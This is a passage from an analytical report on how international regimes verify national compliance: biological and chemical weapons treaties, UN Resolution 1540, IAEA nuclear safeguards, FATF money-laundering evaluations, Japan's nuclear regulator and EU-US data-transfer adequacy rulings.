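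The Soviet Union was one of those five members and one of the three governments that kept the convention's official texts, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a large, nominally civilian research organisation that hid much of the work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Smithson gives the death toll as 64. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and few countries apart from the United States disputed this. The truth emerged mainly through defectors and a change of government. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union and then Russia had maintained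 the programme in violation of the convention.

The Soviet government was itself violating the basic prohibition in Article I, so the freedom Article IV leaves to states was not the cause. A strict criminal law would have made no difference, because prosecutors answered to the leadership that was funding the weapons. Only an institution independent of that leadership could have stopped the programme, and the Soviet Union had none.

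Inspectors might have helped, but their job would have been difficult. A state with a biological programme needs no large stockpile, since it can grow what it needs from small samples, and much of the equipment can also be used to make vaccines. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw much that made them suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. Regular visits would at least have made such a large programme harder and more expensive to hide.

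### Half a century without a verification system

Governments negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets.

In December 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, with a mandate that includes verification, national implementation and possible legally binding measures. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before the next review conference, due by 2027. In December 2024 the group came close to recommending two new bodies, one to organise assistance between countries and one to review advances in science, but it did not reach the consensus it needed. CBW Events reported that the group was still debating compliance, verification and national implementation in 2025.

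By late 2026 the convention still had no inspectorate or binding verification system. The group has produced detailed proposals and helped governments see where they disagree. Even if the group reaches agreement, it can only make recommendations, and a conference of the parties would still have to adopt them.

The parties to the biological treaty postponed the question of verification in 1972 and still have not answered it, which may be the treaty's clearest lesson for anyone designing another. Governments disagree about whether verification could work, and the consensus rule gives every sceptical government a veto.

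### Resolution 1540 and its matrix

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after investigators had exposed a Pakistani-led network selling nuclear technology. The resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the weapons treaties. Each state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also secure dangerous materials and control its borders and exports.

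The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective". "Appropriate" allows for differences between legal systems, and it would be unreasonable to expect the same export controls from Germany and Tuvalu. "Effective" seems to require results. The Council set up a committee of its own 15 members, with a small group of experts, to check for them.

The experts fill in a matrix for each state, with several hundred fields based on the resolution's requirements. One field might cover whether the state prohibits the manufacture of biological weapons. For each requirement, the experts record whether the state has a legal framework and whether it has penalties or other means of enforcement, and they cite the relevant law. They rely on the state's own reports and on other official information. By 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report. The committee counted 140 states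 with laws against proliferation in 2011, up from 65 five years earlier.

This is good evidence that the resolution prompted governments to legislate, although some of the increase may come from better reporting. It is hardly evidence that the laws work, because the enforcement column records only whether a penalty exists, not whether anyone has investigated a suspect or stopped a shipment. A state could fill every field even if its customs officers took bribes. The committee warns that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. The OECD's reviews of bribery laws, by contrast, cover how prosecutors handled particular cases.

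The resolution does nothing directly about governments that want the weapons for themselves. It relies on each government being willing to police its own population, an assumption that was wrong for the Soviet Union but would have been right for Japan.

### Which failures came from free choice?

The three designs differ more in their checks than in the freedom they give to domestic institutions.

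| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | States, and through them people and companies | States, and through them people and companies | Non-state actors |
| Domestic duty | Criminal law, control of chemicals, a National Authority | "Any necessary measures" | "Appropriate effective laws" and controls on materials |
| Outside checks | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections | Annual exchange of information, consultation, complaints to the Security Council | Reports and the committee's matrix |

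Free choice of institutions can explain only the milder failures, such as slow updates to national lists of chemicals. The *Bond* case caused uncertainty, but a state prosecutor could still act. The 63 countries with incomplete or unreported legislation are a more serious problem, and free choice doesn't explain it, because Article VII requires them to legislate. They have been slow, usually because they lack staff, expertise or political interest, and the treaty has no automatic penalty for delay.

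The American exemptions are harder to classify. Congress used its freedom over domestic law to restrict access to suspicious sites and independent analysis of samples, two functions that other parties relied on. A treaty can allow warrants and still prevent this by listing the functions that no domestic law may restrict. Someone would also have to object if a powerful party restricted them anyway.

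The worst failures came from governments that chose to break their promises. Inspection reduces this danger but does not eliminate it. The OPCW has verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile its members declared. Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), nevertheless accused Russia of using Novichok in England and riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such accusations. Its criminal code prohibits chemical weapons, so on paper its law performs the required function.

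Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared an arsenal and handed it over for destruction. OPCW inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, there were still concerns about large quantities of undeclared or unverified weapons, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025). The treaty and its inspectorate stayed the same, but the new government wanted the weapons found. It re-established the National Authority and began to work with the inspectors. In August 2026 it destroyed 42 munitions from the old programme with the OPCW's help, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (2026).

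## How do nuclear inspectors rely on control systems they did not design?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work mostly from accounts that countries keep themselves. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons counts its own uranium and plutonium, through whatever office it chooses, and the IAEA checks the count. Chemical weapons inspectors also start from national declarations, but in the nuclear system the quality of a country's own controls helps determine how much it is inspected.

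Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) renounce nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are checks that nobody has turned civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agreements follow the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

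### The state counts and the IAEA checks

Three paragraphs of the template divide the work:

- Paragraph 7 requires the state to run a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material. The IAEA verifies that system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements, and must take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system".
- Paragraph 31 tells the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication.
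- Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect. The list includes how promptly the state reports, whether its figures agree with the inspectors' own, and whether the people who run the plants are functionally independent of the national system.

Paragraph 32 requires the national system to measure what arrives, leaves and remains, and to estimate the error in those measurements. The system must also investigate any difference between what a sender shipped and what the receiver got, take stock periodically, and report to the IAEA. A report on a change in stock is due within 30 days of the end of the month. The instruments and methods must meet the latest international standards or "be equivalent in quality" to them.

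This standard is almost entirely about functions. It leaves open whether a ministry, a regulator or a separate agency keeps the accounts. Even its independence requirement is narrower than the Egmont Group's new rules for financial intelligence units, because it concerns whether plants check themselves, not how the chief accountant is appointed.

### How much material, and how soon?

The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities", which requires a numerical threshold. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in manufacturing.

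The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. These conversion times are the basis for detection times, which determine how often inspectors have to look. The last column below gives the IAEA's traditional goals, which it now adjusts by country.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
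|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for metal, so a well-prepared state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its components ready before the next one.

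The quantities may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by an American environmental group that an unskilled maker would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium to build a bomb about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and a skilled maker 3 kg. But Moore calculates that halving the IAEA's figure would require an agency that is chronically short of money to inspect about twice as often. The 8 kg threshold is therefore partly a budget decision. It is still useful because every government knows what the inspectors are looking for and the same number applies to all of them.

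### From a plant's books to a conclusion

Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder. The factory's figures are invented, but the equation and the expected error come from the IAEA glossary.

1. The operator starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. According to the books, 70 kg should remain.
2. The operator stops the plant, measures everything and finds 68 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", which is (60 + 300 − 290) − 68 = 2 kg. Some difference is normal, since powder sticks to pipes and filters and no instrument is perfect.
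3. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.5 per cent at this kind of plant, or 1.5 kg on 300 kg. If it sets an alarm that an innocent plant would trigger one year in twenty, the threshold is about 2.5 kg. A 2 kg difference does not reach it.
4. Inspectors now test whether the operator's figures are true. They compare the books with shipping documents, count and weigh containers, measure radiation, check seals and cameras, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria.
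5. If all this agrees, the IAEA reports the 2 kg to the state with its margin of error and concludes that it has found no sign of diversion.

Step 4 is necessary because a thief can hide a loss from the accounts. If he takes 8 kg of plutonium and keeps the accounts accurate, the loss will almost certainly set off the alarm. But if he fills some cans with a dummy material and reports that nothing is missing, the accounts will balance, and only a measurement by someone else will reveal the theft.

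The method is weaker at larger plants. If the factory handled ten times as much plutonium, the expected error would be 15 kg and the threshold about 25 kg. The test would then miss an 8 kg theft about 87 per cent of the time. Inspectors at large plants therefore depend more on cameras, seals and more frequent balances, which catch a loss before a year's errors accumulate.

The template also caps routine inspection. For the smaller factory, the cap is about 520 inspector-days a year (30 times the square root of 300). The number the IAEA uses depends partly on the national system. The operator and the national authority are supposed to test the missing 2 kg before the IAEA does.

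### A national office, Euratom and ABACC

Most countries use a national authority to count their nuclear material. Canada's is its nuclear regulator, while Australia's is an office in the foreign affairs department. Some authorities send inspectors into plants, while others, in countries with little nuclear material, do little more than collect reports. The IAEA acknowledges that the effectiveness of these national systems "may differ widely". Counting material is a separate job from keeping reactors safe, which Japan's regulators failed to do before the Fukushima accident.

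EU countries also have a regional inspectorate. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, European Commission officials inspect civil nuclear plants and keep accounts of the nuclear material. These safeguards are in addition to the IAEA's (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 2024). Unlike the IAEA, Euratom can punish a company directly. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months because it had broken the safeguards rules.

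The two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work at the same plants. In 1992 they agreed to share instruments and laboratory work, and to send one inspector when a task did not need two. The IAEA kept the right to reach its own conclusions.

The third arrangement is the most relevant to rival states. Argentina and Brazil built enrichment plants in secret under military governments and refused comprehensive safeguards. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) by treaty to run a common accounting system. According to ABACC's *Regional Arrangements* (2017), the treaty took effect on 12 December, and the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement the same month.

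According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, ABACC appoints inspectors, carries out inspections and evaluates the results. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so each country has a motive to inspect thoroughly that a national office checking its own country's plants may lack.

| | National authority | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
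| Who inspects | The country's own officials, if anyone | European Commission officials | Experts from the other country |
| What the IAEA shares | The accounts, and sometimes laboratories | The accounts, instruments, laboratory work and joint inspections | The accounts, instruments and joint inspections |
| Main weakness | The state checks itself | Two inspectorates may duplicate work | Two governments could collude |

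In all three cases, the IAEA examines the plant's design, takes its own measurements, tests the material balance and draws the conclusion. It can let Euratom or ABACC staff carry the instruments, but it can't adopt their conclusions as its own. This independence makes the different weaknesses in the table's last row tolerable. For example, Argentina and Brazil could not hide a shortage by colluding if the IAEA's own samples showed it.

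ABACC is encouraging evidence that former rivals can check each other, but its inspections probably strengthened a reconciliation that was already under way. Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule by 1985, and their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants before ABACC existed.

### Iraq's accounts were in order

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. In the 1980s, inspectors came to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been.

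After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method most countries had abandoned decades earlier, and was also working on centrifuges. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors visited. On 28 June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away separator parts.

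The accounts of the declared material had been basically sound, but nobody had been checking whether they were complete. The agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but in practice routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and the state's agreement, and it had never used this power to look for a secret site.

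Iraq's system performed its listed functions of measuring, recording and reporting, but the objective also required searching for material outside the books, which nobody was doing. Better bookkeeping would not have filled this gap. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract enough uranium for one nuclear weapon from its declared fuel, and stopped only when the bombing started the following January.

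### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993. The first part, which NTI dates from January 1996, needed no new legal powers. Inspectors started taking environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, which can contain traces of secret enrichment. They also made some visits to declared plants without notice. The second part needed new powers, so in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol that states could add to their agreements.

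Besides its nuclear material, a state with the Protocol has to declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. The IAEA can visit these places to check whether the declarations are complete. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site for another purpose.

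The IAEA glossary also describes the limits on this access. The IAEA may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can arrange a visit to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If a state cannot let them into a particular place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The broader conclusion covers secret activity, which the IAEA had not asked about in Iraq, but it is less certain than a material balance because no equation gives the margin of error for a search for activity that may not exist.

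States do not have to accept the Protocol. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, decided that buyers of enrichment technology should have the Protocol in force or, in the meantime, take part in a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's board. The wording fits Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted the Protocol but had a regional system in ABACC. It is doubtful that the two are equivalent, because the Protocol exists to find undeclared activities. ABACC checks declared material as well as anyone does, but it gives the IAEA none of the Protocol's extra access.

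### Should every state get the same inspections?

From 1988 the IAEA wrote uniform criteria for each type of plant. Similar reactors got similar inspections wherever they were, because the agency assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted fuel into a bomb. Inspectors therefore spent a large share of their time on countries with many plants, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, whether or not anyone suspected them.

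Under the state-level concept, which the IAEA named in 2004, the agency looks at each country as a whole. Its analysts identify every technically plausible way that country could acquire one significant quantity, and concentrate inspections on the steps that matter most. Used fuel, for example, is a less urgent concern in a country that cannot extract the plutonium from it.

Russia led the objections to this from 2012. Critics said that the IAEA would treat states unequally, that officials would make political judgements about which governments to trust, and that information from foreign intelligence services might influence them.

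The IAEA answered in two reports, in 2013 and 2014. States with the same type of agreement have the same objectives, and only the inspection plan differs. The analysis of routes does not consider a government's intentions. Differences between countries come from a closed list of six factors, which the IAEA calls objective:

- the type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the country
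- its nuclear plants and technical abilities
- the quality of its accounting system
- whether particular measures, such as short-notice inspections, are feasible there
- how well it cooperates
- the IAEA's past experience in the country

The IAEA also said that the concept gives the agency no new rights and imposes no new duties on states. The General Conference of IAEA member states has since welcomed the clarifications (IAEA, 2025).

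The legal part of this reply seems right, because paragraph 81 had let inspections vary with the quality of national systems since 1972. The claim of objectivity is weaker, because judging how well a government cooperates takes discretion. The plan for each country is also an internal IAEA document, so a government that feels singled out cannot compare its treatment with its neighbour's. Publishing more of the reasoning would help, but it would also show a cheating government where inspectors are likely to look.

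The treaty itself contains a much larger inequality, because the five nuclear-weapon states have only voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA picks plants to inspect from a list the state offers. The United States and China have therefore never accepted the comprehensive inspections they expect of almost everyone else. Even under a comprehensive agreement, paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors.

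### Agreements in force, and Iran

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA (2025). Of these 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states at the end of 2024 with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol, and four with neither. Two of those four, Guinea and Somalia, brought both into force in 2026.

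In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the broader conclusion for 2025 covered 75 states, the same number the IAEA reported for 2024. The evaluation was still going on for another 63 states with the Protocol. So for most states, the IAEA vouches at best for the material it knows about.

The IAEA can no longer verify all the nuclear material that Iran has declared. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency since May 1974. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, by the IAEA's estimate, which is more than ten significant quantities. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA (2025), replied that a national law may bind Iran domestically but cannot bind the IAEA. This applies to inspections the rule that a state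 cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Grossi was right about the law, but a year later, according to the EU, inspectors still could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

### What inspectors could rely on

Inspectors can use the accounting records of a government they distrust because of three features of nuclear material. If any one of these features were missing, the inspectors would be much worse off.

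Inspectors can count nuclear material, and a theft creates a shortage. Counting would not reveal the theft of a biological agent, because a thief needs only a tiny sample, or of software such as an AI model, because copying it leaves the original in place. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need to count something else.

Governments also agreed on quantities. The 8 kg figure may be too high, but inspectors can use it to determine how precise to be and when they can stop. If the parties had agreed only to prevent the diversion of "dangerous amounts", every discrepancy would have led to an argument about whether it mattered.

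Finally, the IAEA can take its own measurements. A plutonium sample gives the same reading no matter who owns the laboratory, if the chemists are competent and nobody has tampered with the sample. Inspectors therefore don't need to know whether a ministry is honest or how its officials got their jobs, at least for declared material. Where no such measurement is available, inspectors have to judge the officials and their institution directly.

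## How can outsiders judge whether an unfamiliar institution works?

When outsiders have no physical evidence to measure, such as a plutonium sample, they must judge the institution itself, which can look much better than it is. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments' adoption of the outward forms of working states to "camouflage a persistent lack of function".

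### Form without function

The idea of mimicry comes from biology. Some harmless snakes have the colours of venomous ones, so predators leave them alone. "Isomorphic" comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field often become similar because similarity makes them look legitimate, whether or not it makes them work better.

Outsiders such as aid donors can easily tell whether a government has passed a law, opened an agency or trained its staff, but not whether fewer officials take bribes. An agency that adopts the approved institutional forms therefore keeps its funding even if it achieves little, while a manager who tries something unfamiliar risks losing it. Front-line staff learn that completing the paperwork is safer than solving the problem, and this can continue for decades even if everyone is honest.

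Pritchett and colleagues describe a second problem, premature load bearing, in which outsiders expect so much of a new organisation that it never has a chance to learn. If a treaty gave a regulator with ten employees the same duties as a large American agency, its staff would probably spend most of their time writing reports to show they were complying.

The evidence that state capability grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for why. In a 2012 version of the paper, Pritchett and colleagues estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will need many decades to reach India's level of capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because such estimates assume that past trends continue, so a country that has barely improved will seem to need thousands of years. War and poverty could also explain much of the stagnation.

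Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) provides more direct evidence. It compares how long getting permits and clearing imports should take under the law, according to local experts, with how long firms said they had taken. The legal times were a poor guide to the firms' experience, so an outsider who read only the rules would have learned little about how officials behaved.

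A treaty that accepts different institutions gives weak states no single model to copy, which should make them less likely to set up institutions that look right but don't work. They can still meet a functional definition on paper, though. If the treaty requires a body that "receives and analyses incident reports", a government can set up an office that only receives reports, files them and publishes an annual total.

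### South Africa's two scores

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose definition of a financial intelligence unit was the first example of functional equivalence, tries to separate form from function by giving each country two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance with its 40 recommendations, which FATF describes as having the necessary laws, regulations and legal instruments in place. The second covers effectiveness on 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate their profits. FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* keeps the two assessments separate.

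Assessors from other countries or international bodies study a country's laws, visit it, and examine its statistics and cases. They then rate the effectiveness of its system as high, substantial, moderate or low. The country "must demonstrate" that its system works, according to a summary of the methodology by FATF (2020). If it supplies no evidence, the assessors must conclude that the system is ineffective.

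South Africa's evaluation, which an IMF team led and FATF published in October 2021, shows how far the two marks can diverge.

| | 2021 evaluation | Late 2023, after new laws |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with which South Africa was compliant or largely compliant | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Outcomes with high or substantial effectiveness | 0 of 11 | Not rated again |

South Africa had a capable financial intelligence unit, and police used its work to investigate crimes such as fraud. But the police lacked the skills and resources to pursue money laundering itself. The evaluation attributed this partly to "state capture", the years in which businesspeople close to President Jacob Zuma gained influence over appointments and public contracts. State capture weakened the agencies from inside without changing their names or legal powers, so someone reading the statutes would not have noticed.

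Parliament fixed most of the laws in December 2022, little more than a year after the evaluation. FATF still put South Africa on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring two months later, largely because it wanted to see more investigations and prosecutions. It took until October 2025 for South Africa to convince other governments that officials were using the laws and to come off the list.

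Many other countries score better on paper than in practice. According to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, a 2022 FATF report found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but put effectiveness at only 21 per cent. The size of this gap means little, because the two scales differ and "substantial" effectiveness may be harder to achieve than "largely compliant" laws. But the rise in technical compliance shows that governments respond to a published checklist.

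### Do the scores predict results?

Nobody has shown that a high effectiveness score means less money laundering. Levi, Reuter and Halliday found in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that the evaluations made little systematic use of data. There is also no reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so researchers have nothing to check the scores against. Ronald Pol argues that most of the 11 outcomes measure official activity. A country can increase its prosecutions and confiscations without reducing crime.

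Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided the problem by testing one safeguard themselves, the international requirement that firms setting up companies for clients identify the owner. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries.

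The experiment covered only one rule, and most of it took place before FATF began to score the 11 outcomes, so it can't be used to judge whether those scores are accurate. It does show that reputation is a bad guide. Firms in the Cayman Islands were more likely to ask for a passport than firms in the United States, which few governments would have guessed in 2012.

Effectiveness scores are expert opinions that nobody has validated, but they are probably still much better than a count of laws, because the assessors look at real cases that the country has to produce. For South Africa, the scores showed a weakness that the technical marks did not fully reflect.

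### Japan's nuclear regulator

Money laundering happens every day, so assessors have plenty of cases to examine. But a nuclear regulator may work for decades without a serious accident, and during that time a good regulator and a bad one can have the same record.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, lets each party organise its own regulator. Article 8 requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence and resources, and requires "an effective separation" between its functions and those of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The separation requirement is a functional standard, because a regulator could in principle meet it while sharing a building or even a minister with the promoters.

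The parties check each other's compliance through peer review. Every three years, each writes a report on its own safety system, answers the others' written questions and discusses the report with them confidentially at a meeting. Countries receive no grades, and the convention has no penalty for a poor report. In the OECD's anti-bribery reviews, by contrast, examiners from other countries write a report that the country under review cannot block.

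Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's regulatory and promotional sides during their careers. A separate commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked the agency's work. Japan maintained that this arrangement met Article 8.

In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, the IAEA sent a team of foreign regulators to review the agency. The review was separate from the convention's meetings and more thorough, though the team spent less than a week in Japan. It judged the agency to be effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

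Some of the evidence against that judgement was already public. In 2000 an engineer had told the government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was concealing damage to its reactors. The regulators gave his name to the company and took two years to make the falsified records public. Other evidence came out only in 2011, when a different utility disclosed that in August 2007, two months after the team's visit, the agency had asked it to plant favourable questions at a public meeting about plutonium fuel. By helping a company win over the public, the agency was promoting nuclear power, whatever its formal role.

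On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off almost all its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and could demand documents. It concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Among its findings were:

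- The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. The regulators did not make the company act.
- In 1993 the Cabinet Office commission's predecessor had considered making utilities prepare for a long power failure. It asked the utilities themselves to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary.
- TEPCO knew more about its plants than the regulators did, and used this to delay new rules or weaken them.

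The parliamentary commission had the advantage of hindsight, and the IAEA's team could not have forced anyone to hand over documents. But the team could have asked for examples of decisions that the agency had imposed over a utility's strong objections. Whether the agency had ever acted independently was more useful to know than whether it was able to, which was the team's main focus.

Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and its staff generally may not return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The new structure doesn't prevent companies from influencing a regulator that depends on them for information. The best evidence that it works better is that the authority has made decisions the industry disliked. In November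 2024, for instance, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor. This was the first such refusal under the rules the authority introduced after the accident.

### "Essentially equivalent" protection

The EU's courts judge foreign institutions by a legal test and can end an arrangement that fails it. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it well enough. If the European Commission finds a country's protection sufficient, it can issue an "adequacy decision", which lets companies transfer data there freely.

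Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, challenged the first such arrangement with the United States after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data American intelligence agencies could obtain from companies such as Facebook. In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice interpreted adequate protection as protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. A foreign country may use different means if they are effective in practice, which is a test of functional equivalence, though the Court did not call it that. The Court annulled the European Commission's decision approving the arrangement, partly because the Commission had never established that American law limited surveillance or gave Europeans a legal remedy.

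The second arrangement, of 2016, added an ombudsperson, a senior official in the US State Department who would look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court found that this official could not do the job of an independent tribunal. She reported to the Secretary of State and had no special protection against dismissal, and there was no sign that she could give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the two cases as finding that American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for both privacy and redress.

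The United States responded in October 2022 with a Data Protection Review Court. It sits within the executive branch because American constitutional law would have prevented many Europeans from suing in an ordinary federal court. Its judges, unlike the ombudsperson, come from outside the executive, serve fixed terms and can issue binding decisions. In July 2023 the European Commission accepted the court in a third adequacy decision, which approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

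Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision too. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It noted that the judges can be removed "only by the Attorney General and only for cause", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US Data Privacy Framework in Latombe case*. It also held that agencies can collect data in bulk without prior permission if a court can review it afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

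The General Court was right not to insist on an ordinary court created by statute, since what matters is whether the judges can rule against the government and be obeyed. But nearly all its evidence was rules and assurances. The review court works in secret and does not tell complainants whether anyone spied on them, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has ever ordered an intelligence agency to stop anything.

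EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that the General Court also judged the situation as it was when the European Commission adopted the decision in 2023, whereas earlier case law had considered the situation at the time of the legal challenge. This excluded everything President Donald Trump had done since taking office in January 2025.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex (2025). *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

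### When the foreign institution changes

The Data Privacy Framework also relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American companies' privacy promises. In the adequacy decision, the European Commission described the FTC as independent because the president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both its Democratic members without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted lawfully and that the limits on removing members were unconstitutional, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

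A month later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to assess what the ruling meant for the adequacy decision. Its letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), called independent supervision one of the key elements of essentially equivalent protection. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, wants the decision withdrawn. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the group counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision.

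Officials on both sides told a conference in November 2026 that the framework was safe. The American official responsible for it, quoted by Duball, saw no "practical impact" because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. The FTC does keep that legal power, but a president who can fire the commissioners may influence which companies they pursue, and Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* expects policy to follow presidential priorities more closely. The disagreement is about whether independence is part of the FTC's function or only one way of performing it. The EU's treaties largely settle this, because they require independent supervision of data protection.

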